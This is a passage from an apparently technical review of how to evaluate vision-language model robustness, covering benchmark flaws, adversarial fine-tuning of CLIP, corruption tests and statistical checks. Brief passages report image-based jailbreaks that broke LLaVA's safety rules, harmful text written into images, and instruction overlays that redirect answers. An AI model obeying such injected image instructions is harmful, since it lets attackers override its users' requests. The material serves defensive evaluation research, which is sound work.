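Much of this evidence could reflect flaws in the tests rather than in the models. If a question gives away its answer, a well-informed person with normal sight would also get it right without the picture. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. It attributes these scores to clues in the wording and to the models' prior knowledge.

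A model's score may barely change without images because the benchmark hardly requires them. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models understand what groups of people think. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points on average and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 0.5, which the paper calls "severe visual blindness". But human scores fell by only 4.0 points, from about 90% to 86%. The transcripts contained nearly everything needed to answer the questions, so no model could have shown much use of the images.

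A no-image run is not enough to decide which questions need the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into four types: answerable from either source, mainly from the image, mainly from the text, or only from both together. It does this by combining an estimate of where the information lies with the success rates of many models given the text, the image, both or neither. If models succeed 30% of the time with text, 25% with the image and 80% with both, the 50-point gain over text alone marks a question that needs both.

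Each part of the method can mislead on its own. A photograph answers a question about the colour of a pavement, but the wording makes "grey" the obvious choice. Conversely, models that are bad at charts will fail a chart question with or without the chart, which makes the chart look irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and report that the combined method matched those labels better than six alternatives.

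Better questions wouldn't remove every failure, though. Flaws in a benchmark don't explain why a model invents a licence plate. In Lan and colleagues' test with swapped photographs, the question could be answered from the picture, and some models still said "yes" about half the time or more. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) compares questions whose answers fit common sense with questions about counterintuitive scenes. When pure noise replaced the pictures, accuracy on the common-sense questions averaged about 95%, far higher than on the counterintuitive ones. A model with such strong expectations will do well until the picture shows something unusual, which is when people most need it to use the picture.

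Model A's 86% robustness score in the invented example is inflated whether the questions were too easy or the model made little use of the image. The cause matters when someone tries to fix the problem, because a developer can retrain a model but can't rewrite its users' questions.

Retraining reduces unsupported answers but can also make models refuse valid images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained models on each question with its correct image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, and rewarded them for declining to answer in the last three cases. Across all 15 training runs, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 14.8% of valid images on average, up from 2.6% before training, and in the worst run InternVL3-8B refused 44% of them.

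## Does resistance to adversarial perturbations carry over to other failures?

Resistance to adversarial perturbations carries over to some other failures, but others get worse. Image encoders trained to resist small perturbations are also more robust than ordinary encoders to some related attacks and to JPEG compression, but less robust to fog, low contrast and most kinds of blur. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model with a good score on an adversarial benchmark will resist other failures.

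### What 204 image classifiers showed

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers on 213 tests. Some tests altered existing photographs with corruptions or with PGD attacks of up to 2/255. Others, which the paper calls natural distribution shifts, used new, unaltered photographs. One of these is ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Every standard classifier scored lower on it than on the original test set.

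Comparing robustness across models is awkward because a more accurate model usually does better on the new photographs too. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is still slightly ahead, but it lost 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is how far a model exceeds the score that its ordinary accuracy predicts:

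ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the original test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the new-test accuracy expected of a standard model with the same acc₁, and comes from a line fitted to 78 classifiers trained without any robustness method. Relative robustness is τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model produced by applying a robustness method to f.

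A method can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness. In an invented example, a standard model scores 76% on the original test and 63% on the new one, and adversarial training lowers these scores to 60% and 50%. If standard models that score 60% on the original test usually score 47% on the new one, effective robustness is +3 points. Relative robustness is −13 points, so anyone who used the adversarially trained model on new photographs would get worse results than with the standard model.

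Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions. These figures use averages over many attacks or corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted the results on new photographs better, but none did so consistently.

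Taori and colleagues also found exceptions. Training on much larger and more varied datasets raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by up to 2.1 points, although one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset of neighbouring video frames and 4.9 on another. These frames look almost identical to people, which makes this the natural shift most like a small perturbation. But among models with the same ResNet-50 architecture, the adversarially trained versions were still less accurate on these frames than the undefended ones, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

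Adversarial training did best on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and beat its undefended counterpart by 5.7. This may be because renditions keep an object's outline but change its texture, and adversarial training may make a model depend less on fine texture.

### How adversarial fine-tuning changes CLIP

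Researchers have mostly tried to make VLMs more robust by retraining the CLIP vision encoder. For each training image, PGD searches for a harmful perturbation within a size limit, and training then adjusts the encoder to handle the perturbed image better. The two best-known methods, TeCoA and FARE, use different training objectives.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed, uses ImageNet's labels. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors and classifies a picture by finding the most similar caption, such as "A photo of a dog". If f_k(z) is the similarity between image z and the caption for class k, and y is the correct class, TeCoA trains the encoder to minimise

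max over |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε of −log( exp f_y(z) ÷ Σₖ exp f_k(z) )

This training objective rewards the encoder for keeping an attacked picture of a dog closer to "dog" than to the other 999 class names, but not for preserving information about the colour of the dog's collar or the text on a sign behind it.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE to avoid this. FARE needs no labels and minimises

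max over |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the original CLIP encoder. It rewards the new encoder for giving an attacked image the same vector that the original gave the clean image. The new encoder can then replace the old one inside LLaVA without any retraining of the language model.

In both formulas, z only ranges over images within the perturbation budget, so neither method directly trains the encoder to handle blur, rotation or a misleading label. FARE also trains the new encoder to copy the original's mistakes. If CLIP encodes a clock with a "taxi" note on it much like a taxi, FARE's loss is lowest when the new encoder does the same.

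The table shows the performance lost through the training, using results from Schlarmann and colleagues. The 4/255 in a heading is the perturbation budget used in training. The last three rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. POPE's F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of objects present that the model found.

| Test (%) | Original CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
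|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 74.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 75.2 |
| Average accuracy, 13 other datasets | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| The same 13, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 32.4 | 31.9 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy | 87.9 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 74.3 |
| TextVQA accuracy | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 20.7 |
| TextVQA accuracy, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| POPE, F1 score | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 |

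Most of the harm from adversarial training does not show up in ImageNet accuracy. TeCoA kept its ImageNet accuracy because it trained on ImageNet's own labels, but it lost 19 points on the other datasets. Performance at reading text also dropped sharply, and LLaVA made more mistakes about which objects were in a picture. Taori and colleagues saw a gain on ImageNet-R in one classifier, but CLIP showed no such gain.

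More extensive adversarial training lowers clean performance much less. Malik and colleagues installed AdvXLCLIP-L in LLaVA, an encoder the same size as CLIP's that was trained on adversarial examples from the start, using image–text pairs from the web. Its clean caption score on COCO was 120.3, against 121.3 for standard CLIP, and it kept 53.1 under the ensemble attack at 8/255, where standard CLIP kept 1.6 and FARE 17.9. Adversarially training the rest of LLaVA while keeping the standard CLIP encoder lowered the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the ensemble attack still reduced it to zero.

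*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that earlier methods neglected language. It reports that training with richer text, including descriptions of an object's properties, produces strong robustness with high clean accuracy.

### Other attacks

Resistance carries over to attacks that resemble those used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed COCO images at 4/255 to attack OpenFlamingo, another VLM built on CLIP, then showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with the standard encoder and 108.8 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

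Resistance also carried over to attacks with a different goal. With the standard CLIP encoder, an image optimised at 16/255 to break LLaVA's safety rules raised the number of harmful prompts that worked from 12 to 24 out of 40. With FARE, the number rose only from 13 to 15. At 64/255, far outside the training budget, 36 prompts worked with standard CLIP and 23 with FARE.

Malik and colleagues report a similar benefit on about 1,200 prompts. However, their 2026 paper and an earlier one from their group list identical counts for different budgets and encoders, so at least one of the tables is mislabelled.

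*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack that writes harmful text into an image, with no limit on how much the pixels can change. The attack succeeded 62.4% of the time with standard CLIP, 55.9% with FARE and 48.1% with a much larger adversarially trained encoder. The models with lower attack success rates may simply have been worse at reading the harmful text, rather than more robust, since the same three versions scored 44.1%, 33.4% and 24.3% on clean TextVQA images.

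### Blur, noise and fog

Malik and colleagues also ran LLaVA on 15 corruptions at five severities. The table shows the percentage of its score that each version lost between the mildest and the strongest severity, for COCO captions and VQAv2 questions.

| Corruption | Captions: CLIP | Captions: FARE | Captions: AdvXLCLIP-L | Questions: CLIP | Questions: FARE | Questions: AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
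| Lower contrast | 31 | 94 | 95 | 13 | 31 | 37 |
| Fog | 14 | 84 | 61 | 8 | 21 | 18 |
| Motion blur | 22 | 61 | 47 | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Defocus blur | 27 | 61 | 47 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| Glass blur | 59 | 70 | 52 | 28 | 25 | 24 |
| Gaussian noise | 34 | 56 | 31 | 19 | 24 | 15 |
| Elastic distortion | 34 | 33 | 24 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| JPEG compression | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 2 | −1 |

Of the 15 corruptions, FARE did better than standard CLIP on 2 in captioning and 3 in question answering, and AdvXLCLIP-L did better on 5 and 7, respectively. On both tasks, AdvXLCLIP-L lost less than standard CLIP under glass blur, elastic distortion, JPEG compression and two kinds of noise, all of which disturb fine detail. Elastic distortion and glass blur were also among the most harmful changes for newer VLMs in Saxena and colleagues' tests, so this benefit could matter in practice.

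The losses are larger, though. Lower contrast reduced the caption scores of every adversarially trained version to almost nothing. The question scores fell less, partly because a model can answer some VQAv2 questions from the wording alone.

The measure starts from the mildest corruption instead of the clean image, so it leaves out any damage done by that corruption and the accuracy lost in training. The corruptions also include no rotations, flips or crops, so these results don't show whether adversarial training helps with most geometric changes.

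Random noise can even reduce adversarial damage. When Malik and colleagues added noise to attacked images before giving them to the standard model, the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and its answers improved substantially. Adversarial perturbations depend on precise pixel values, which noise disrupts. The defence still worked when the attacker knew the model would add noise, but not against an attacker who also had full access to the defence.

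### Misleading text and difficult photographs

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), provides the most direct evidence that adversarial fine-tuning can make other failures worse. (This is a different group from the one that attacked commercial models with transferred images.) The paper covers 22 models, including three versions of OpenAI's CLIP, six adversarially fine-tuned versions (four FARE and two TeCoA), and four versions of SigLIP2, a newer encoder family from Google.

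The RTA-100 test has 1,000 photographs of objects with a printed or handwritten label naming something else, like the sticky notes that misled LLaVA-1.6. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unedited photographs that people recognise about 90% of the time. It includes only pictures that ResNet-50, a common classifier, got wrong while giving the correct class less than 15% probability.

The last test used a genetic algorithm to search for prompts that made an image generator produce pictures of animals that a classifier got wrong. One such prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The pictures look nothing like pixel noise, but the search still optimised them to cause errors. The search also used CLIP to check that each picture still matched its animal, so the test isn't neutral between CLIP and other models.

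The fine-tuned encoders averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than standard CLIP on both, although the two groups did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Standard CLIP, however, scored only 38.25% on the generated animals. SigLIP2 did best on nearly every test.

The averages for the two CLIP groups may not be comparable, because the paper doesn't state the encoders' sizes or input resolutions. According to Malik and colleagues, the published FARE encoder was fine-tuned on 224-pixel images, while OpenAI also offers a CLIP encoder that takes 336-pixel images. If the three standard encoders included that one, the comparison would favour standard CLIP. If they included OpenAI's smaller encoders, it would favour the fine-tuned group. A fair test would compare each fine-tuned encoder with the model it started from.

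ImageNet-A exaggerates small differences in ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. CLIP models may follow a different curve, but a modest loss of accuracy from fine-tuning could still appear as a very large drop on this dataset.

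Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested frozen encoders with small networks added for each task, which may not reflect how a complete VLM behaves. For question answering, for example, they paired the CLIP encoders with an older network that reads the question without a large language model. Their results therefore apply to the encoder that FARE and TeCoA change, but not necessarily to LLaVA with that encoder installed.

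### Why doesn't resistance carry over?

The simplest explanation is that adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small pixel differences, including those that carry information. Suppose a dark cup stands against a wall 100 brightness levels lighter, and the picture's contrast drops to a twentieth, leaving a difference of 5 levels. A perturbation of 4/255 can lighten the cup by 4 levels and darken the wall by 4, which is more than enough to hide the edge. Training an encoder to give the same output for any perturbation within that budget therefore does little to make it detect the cup. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this excessive invariance in classifiers with guaranteed robustness.

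The contrast results fit this account well. Four adversarially trained encoders with different starting points and training data all lost 94% to 96% of their caption scores, while standard CLIP lost 31%. Malik and colleagues didn't test the mechanism itself, which would require checking whether encoders trained with smaller budgets start to fail at lower contrast.

Lower accuracy on clean images probably explains more of the failures on ImageNet-A, TextVQA and POPE. Raising FARE's training perturbation budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered its average on the 13 other datasets from 67.0% to 61.1% and its POPE score from 80.8 to 76.3. But lower clean accuracy can't explain the contrast results, because AdvXLCLIP-L captions clean images almost as well as standard CLIP and still lost 95%.

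Training data also matters a great deal. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models that it describes as identical in architecture but trained on different data. At medium severity, corruptions made the weakest model fail 25.8% of the time and the strongest 13.2%. Differences in training data may well explain why SigLIP2 did so well in the audit. They explain less of the gap between CLIP and its fine-tuned versions, because FARE and TeCoA start from the finished CLIP model and train for only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

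Some of the damage may come from fine-tuning of any kind. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's useful tendency to recognise objects by shape. Running the same corruption tests on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet for two passes without adversarial examples would show how much of the loss comes from adversarial training.

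## How can an evaluator test for what the benchmark misses?

An evaluator can test all six of the benchmark's assumptions with five checks. One check, a sweep of ordinary image changes, tests two assumptions at once because it uses neither an optimiser nor a pixel budget.

Every check starts from a fixed set of questions with their original images, the model's answers, and its answers from a second, identical run. Some answers change between identical runs, so an evaluator needs to know how many before attributing changes to a blur or a number format.

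| Check | Expected behaviour | What counts as a failure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several attack goals at one budget | Accuracy never falls below the reported robust accuracy | Questions that survive the standard attack but not another one | Random noise of the same strength |
| Same files, different computing setups | The same answers, apart from rare near-ties | More flips than between identical runs, or flips mostly from right to wrong | An identical rerun and a float32 run |
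| Ordinary image changes, including mild ones | The same answer whenever the correct answer stays the same | A drop that holds up on fresh questions | The unedited image, passed through the same editing software |
| Image removed, or object swapped | "Unknown" without an image; a new answer after the swap | A confident answer about a missing picture, or the old answer after a swap | Valid images with the "unknown" option; an edit to an unrelated object |
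| Flips, confidence and output length | All close to their values on clean images | Large changes while accuracy holds steady | The second clean run |

### Testing without an answer key

Differential testing, a method from software testing, can expose errors when nobody knows the right answer. The evaluator gives the same input to two setups and compares the results. Lin and colleagues did this by giving a model the same image under two different tilings. If a question has one right answer and the setups disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The method doesn't show which, and it finds nothing when both make the same mistake.

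Metamorphic testing gives the same setup two related inputs and checks whether the answers are related as expected. An evaluator may not know how many cups are on a table, but the count should stay the same if the photo is darkened slightly. Other changes should alter the answer, so mirroring a photo should turn "left" into "right".

Metamorphic testing suits tasks where labels are scarce. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, defined five metamorphic relations for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They compared a robot's path before and after a change to its inputs, and found failures that checking only whether the robot completed its task would miss. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) used an evolutionary search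 to look for small sets of image changes that make the image-text models CLIP and BLIP fail, and found more failures than random search did. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes VRPTEST, a test that varied the marks people draw on a picture to point at something, and reports that changing a mark's colour, shape or position could change accuracy a lot.

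The weak point is the assumed relation. If A(s) is the set of correct answers to input s, and M(s) is the model's answer, the usual rule is:

if A(s′) = A(s), then M(s′) must be in A(s).

An edit meant to preserve the correct answer can change it without anyone noticing. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens. They used a network to encode photographs as grids of codes, replaced the most common codes with others to make variants, and paraphrased the questions. Filters removed variants that seemed likely to change the correct answer. A separate VLM then judged whether the original answer was still correct for each remaining variant, before seeing the tested model's reply.

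The judge confirmed 81.7% of the 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed, and the rest were mostly invalid inputs or correct answers worded differently. Counting every changed output as a failure would therefore have overstated the number of failures by about 22%, even after filtering. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on roughly nine in ten.

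### Attacks with other goals

The evaluator can first run an attack on the answer, a feature-distance attack and the instability search of Wong and colleagues on the same images, with the same budget and number of steps. Each question is then scored by its worst result. Suppose 40 of 100 questions survive the attack on the answer, 45 the feature-distance attack and 70 the instability search, but only 31 survive all three. Robust accuracy is then at most 31%. The nine questions that survived the attack on the answer but failed another attack are the useful finding, because the first attack missed harmful images that were within the budget.

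Uniform random noise within a budget of 16 levels has a typical size of about 9 levels, while optimised perturbations usually come close to 16. A fairer noise control randomly moves every colour value up or down by the full 16 levels. If the attack keeps the most harmful of several attempts, the control should keep the most harmful of the same number of random draws.

Wong and colleagues summed the objective of their instability search in float64. An evaluator who sums it in float16 could get images that trigger little instability, and so a falsely reassuring score. Rerunning the finished images in float32 helps separate rounding error from ordinary sensitivity.

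### The same file in another setup

The second check is a differential test. The reference run uses float32, one request at a time, and the image-preparation code from the model's developer. Each further run changes only one thing, such as the number format, batch size, processor, JPEG decoder or resizing method, so that the cause of any difference is clear.

Saving the array of numbers that enters the model helps locate the cause of a flip. If the arrays from two runs differ, the image-preparation software contributed to the flip. If they are identical, the flip arose later, in the model's arithmetic or the serving software. The prompt must be identical too, including any date the software inserts.

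Short answers should rarely flip. Even zero flips in 500 questions is consistent with a true flip rate of up to about 0.6%, by the "rule of three" (3 ÷ 500). The setup is adding noise if flips go equally in both directions, but it is making the model worse if they go mostly from right to wrong, as Anthropic's numerical bug did.

### Ordinary changes, including mild ones

Evaluators should test mild changes too, because how severe a change looks is a poor guide to how much it harms performance. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied 27 variations to each image, most of them mild, such as shifts of up to 16 pixels, thin borders, slight cropping, shrinking to 90%, and 30-degree rotations. In one case, shifting a picture by two pixels changed a model's answer about whether it showed two monarch butterflies.

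Across five open models, a single variation changed an average of 4% to 9% of answers on NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about ordinary photographs, but 23% to 52% of images had at least one changed answer across the 27 variations. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 7% and 36%. If every image were equally likely to flip, a 7% chance repeated 27 times would affect 1 − 0.93²⁷, or 86%, of images. The flips are therefore concentrated on a minority of questions, which an evaluator who reports only the average flip rate will miss.

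Models are also more often wrong on those shaky questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 79% of all questions correctly, and 88% of those whose answers stayed the same across every image variation. The stability of small open models' answers even helped predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would get right.

Written overlays need separate treatment. On 92% of the images tested, at least one overlay changed GPT-4o's answer, compared with 8% to 19% for each of the other groups of variations. One overlay was an instruction to answer "I don't know", so a model that follows text in pictures would change its answer on nearly every image. Following such instructions is a security problem, but it isn't evidence of poor vision.

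An evaluator who tests a model on edited images should also pass the unedited image through the same software as a control. Duan and colleagues found that encoding and decoding a picture without any deliberate edit changed the model's output for 4% to 9% of their starting questions, so they compared every edited image with the reconstructed original. The test should also leave out questions about orientation or colour.

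### Missing and swapped images

For the fourth check, the evaluator asks each question with no image and then with an image in which the relevant object has been replaced. Both versions should include "unknown" as an answer option. The missing-image test should use the same message format as the product, because models detect a missing image less often when the prompt implies that one is attached.

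The swap needs two controls. The first uses the same tool to edit an object that the question doesn't mention. If the answer still changes, the model may be reacting to traces of the editing. The second uses the original image with "unknown" still available, because a model that always declines would pass the missing-image test despite being useless. NaturalBench avoids the work of editing by pairing each question with two real photographs that have different answers, so a model that ignores the picture must get at least one wrong.

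An evaluator can also run every question with only the image, only the text, both, and neither, as Zhang and colleagues do. The run with neither shows how often the model can answer correctly from the answer options alone.

### What to record besides accuracy

In all these runs, the evaluator should log every answer, the model's confidence in it and the number of tokens generated. The token count should include any hidden reasoning, because some attacks lengthen the full output without changing the visible answer.

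A model's confidence shows when its answer is about to change. Sui and colleagues follow each question through five severities of the same corruption and separate temporary losses, where a right answer turns wrong and later recovers, from persistent ones. A temporary loss probably means a near-tie between answers, whereas a persistent loss more likely means the image has lost detail the model needed.

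Comparing confidence with and without the image might also flag individual errors. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied models that recognise actions from video and other data, such as motion. Combined confidence fell below the confidence from one source alone more often when the models were wrong than when they were right. Unlike VLMs, these models have a separate classifier for each source, so an evaluator would need to test the idea on VLMs before relying on it.

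### Did the change do real damage?

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, first on clean images and then on blurred ones.

| | Right on blurred | Wrong on blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean | 370 | 30 |
| Wrong on clean | 10 | 90 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, and 40 questions (8%) switch between right and wrong. The total flip rate may be higher, because some wrong answers may have changed to different wrong answers.

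McNemar's test looks only at the 40 questions that switched. If blur did no systematic harm, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 is about 0.002. A quick approximation is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 10)² ÷ 40 = 10,

where b counts the questions that turned wrong and c those that turned right. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

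The two runs used the same 500 questions, and 460 of them came out the same way both times. A paired test accounts for this and gives a standard error of 1.25 points for the 4-point drop, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points. An unpaired test treats the runs as if they used different questions. Its standard error is 2.6 points, so the same drop is only about 1.5 standard errors and p is about 0.13.

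Detecting smaller drops in accuracy takes many more questions. If 4% of answers switch between right and wrong and accuracy truly falls by one percentage point, an evaluator needs about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Finding no significant drop on 500 questions is therefore weak evidence that a change is harmless.

McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent, which they aren't if a dataset has six questions about one photograph. Duan and colleagues handle this with a cluster bootstrap. They draw source images at random with replacement, keep all the results for each one, and recalculate the difference between methods. The spread of that difference over 10,000 repetitions gives the confidence interval.

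Evaluators can also overcount failures if they keep only the questions that the model first got right and count new errors, because random variation can then only turn right answers into wrong ones. If 3% of answers change between identical runs, about 12 of 400 correct answers will become wrong even when the questions are unchanged. For commercial models, Duan and colleagues repeat the original question and each suspected failure five more times and use the majority result.

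### Why the worst of 133 settings is too bad

Saxena and colleagues report each model's largest drop across 133 settings. Each measured drop depends partly on which questions happen to be in the sample. Choosing the largest favours settings where the true drop is large and chance made it look larger, so the reported figure overstates the true drop on average.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose all 133 settings were harmless and each randomly switched 8% of the 532 MMMU-Pro answers between right and wrong. The standard error of each drop would be about 1.2 points. The largest of 133 independent draws from a bell curve averages about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, so the "worst case" would average about 3.2 points by chance alone. The real settings share the same questions, so they aren't independent, and the bias is probably somewhat smaller.

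Molmo2-4B's worst drop on MMMU-Pro was 5.6 points, and luck could explain a good part of it. The drops of 26 to 34 points on MMBench are too large to be luck, especially since the same setting was worst for all nine models.

Fixing the random seeds makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Saxena and colleagues argue that because their settings are deterministic, a stronger change that does less harm reflects the model's true behaviour and not sampling variance. A different 532 questions would still have given different drops.

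A held-out split corrects the bias:

1. Divide the questions at random into two parts.
2. Run all 133 settings on the first part and pick the worst.
3. Run only that setting, and the clean images, on the second part, and report the drop found there.

The questions in the second part played no role in choosing the setting, so chance is as likely to raise the result as to lower it. The result can be slightly too low as an estimate of the worst setting on the list, because step 2 may pick the second-worst by mistake. It also doesn't measure settings that aren't on the list.

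The correction would take little extra compute here. The benchmark uses a 20% sample of each dataset, which leaves the other 80% available. For MMMU-Pro, the sweep takes about 71,000 answers per model, and checking one setting on the remaining questions would add about 4,300.

A similar problem affects significance tests. About seven of 133 harmless settings will look significant by chance at a 5% threshold. Holm's procedure, which Duan and colleagues use, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 133, the next with 0.05 ÷ 132, and so on. The blur result above, with a p-value of 0.002, would be convincing as a single planned test but would miss the threshold of 0.0004 if it were the smallest p-value in a sweep of 133.

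### Automated searches for failures

A fixed list of changes can contain only what somebody thought of. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, an early system for finding failures without such a list. Using a form of differential testing, it searched a large collection of captions for pairs that CLIP's text encoder encoded as nearly the same but a separate language encoder encoded as different, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then described the general patterns in 150 such pairs and wrote new pairs to fit each description.

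MultiMon found 14 patterns, including ignored negation, quantities and spatial relations. New caption pairs written for each pattern act as a held-out test, since a pattern that came from a few odd captions wouldn't produce new failures. For 12 of the 14 patterns, at least half of the new pairs also fooled CLIP. People who checked pictures from five image generators found errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of pairs from a baseline. Without the scraped examples, the language models named only 2 of the 14 patterns, so they weren't just reciting known weaknesses.

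MultiMon tested how models read text. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, search for questions about images that a particular VLM gets wrong. (This group is separate from the one that surveyed attacks on multimodal models.) One VLM writes questions, the target answers them, and a third model checks both. The question writer learns by trial and error from a reward that is roughly

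reward = D · V · (1 − C) − (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, C is 1 if the target answered correctly and 0 if not, and D is higher for questions unlike earlier ones. Without D, the writer could earn rewards by repeating one trick. The writer loses a point for an invalid question, which discourages nonsense that no model could answer.

As training progresses, the questions shift towards small details and combinations of skills. Before any training, 32% of the writer's valid questions about COCO photographs already caused Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers and agreed with people 75% of the time. The true failure rate could therefore differ from the measured one by up to 25 points, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

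*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) uses a similar search while developing a small VLM. A stronger model generates questions for the small one and catalogues its weaknesses, each with a severity score and the questions that expose it. The developers also want to catch bad behaviour that short-answer benchmarks don't show.

Failure rates from any such search are much higher than users will experience, because the search is designed to find failures. Its useful output is the list of failure patterns, and an evaluator can then measure how often each one occurs on ordinary images.

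### Stability across tasks

Stability can also mean doing equally well at different tasks, which is separate from giving the same answer twice. *Evaluating and Advancing Multimodal Large Language Models in Perception Ability Lens* (2024) scores it by comparing each model with a group of others. For model i on subtask j,

zᵢⱼ = (model's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

and the model's instability is the standard deviation of its z-scores over the subtasks of one ability, such as reading text or counting. A model with z-scores of 1, 1 and 1 has an instability of 0, and one with 2, 1 and 0 has about 0.8, although both average 1.

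*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied a metric of this kind to 18 models on 13 benchmarks. Some open models were more accurate than strong closed ones but clearly less stable. During training, improving one ability sometimes made another worse, and these conflicts explained much of the instability.

A model that is equally bad at every task gets a perfect stability score, so the score means little without accuracy. The score also depends on which other models are in the group. An evaluator can use it to choose what to test further, for instance by running the five checks on the task where a model's z-score is lowest.

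### Testing through an API

An evaluator who can only send requests to a commercial model can't compute gradients or choose the number format. For the attack check, they can run only transfer attacks, and a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the model is robust. They can still test a range of ordinary changes to the input, remove or swap images, and record how often answers flip and how long they are.

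An evaluator can do a limited form of differential testing by sending a picture both at full size and already resized, uploading it in two file formats, comparing two hosts of the same open model, or repeating the test at busy and quiet times. These comparisons can show that something in the service affects the results, but not what it is. Logging the date and exact model version of each request makes later changes easier to trace.

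The repeat-run control matters more here because the provider may change the setup at any time. When Duan and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between 2.3% and 4.7% of starting questions got varying answers, depending on the model and task. Each percentage represents only one or two questions out of about 40. The pooled rate is 8 out of 251, or about 3%, which is still a rough estimate.

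If the API hides the model's probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them by asking the same question many times with random sampling. Sui and colleagues' code supports this. The method is expensive because estimating a probability of 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 answers. Testing 500 questions, each in a clean and an altered version, would take 60,000 requests, so it makes sense to try a subset first.

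### What the plan would still miss

The first three checks look for answers that change when they shouldn't, so they can't detect a mistake that never changes. A model that always miscounts overlapping objects will give the same wrong number in every format and under every mild blur. Finding such errors takes new questions with known answers, which is another reason automated question writing is useful. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 tasks, collected from students on an AI course, that are easy for people and hard for models. Leading closed models beat open ones by as much as 10% on these tasks, even where the two did about equally well on established benchmarks.

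The plan also tests one change at a time, but some failures appear only when two changes are combined. In one example from Duan and colleagues, a model correctly matched a photograph to the caption "Two women play tennis on a blue court". It still matched them when only the court's shade and texture changed, and when only the caption changed, to "Two females are playing tennis on a blue court". With both changes, it answered that they didn't match.

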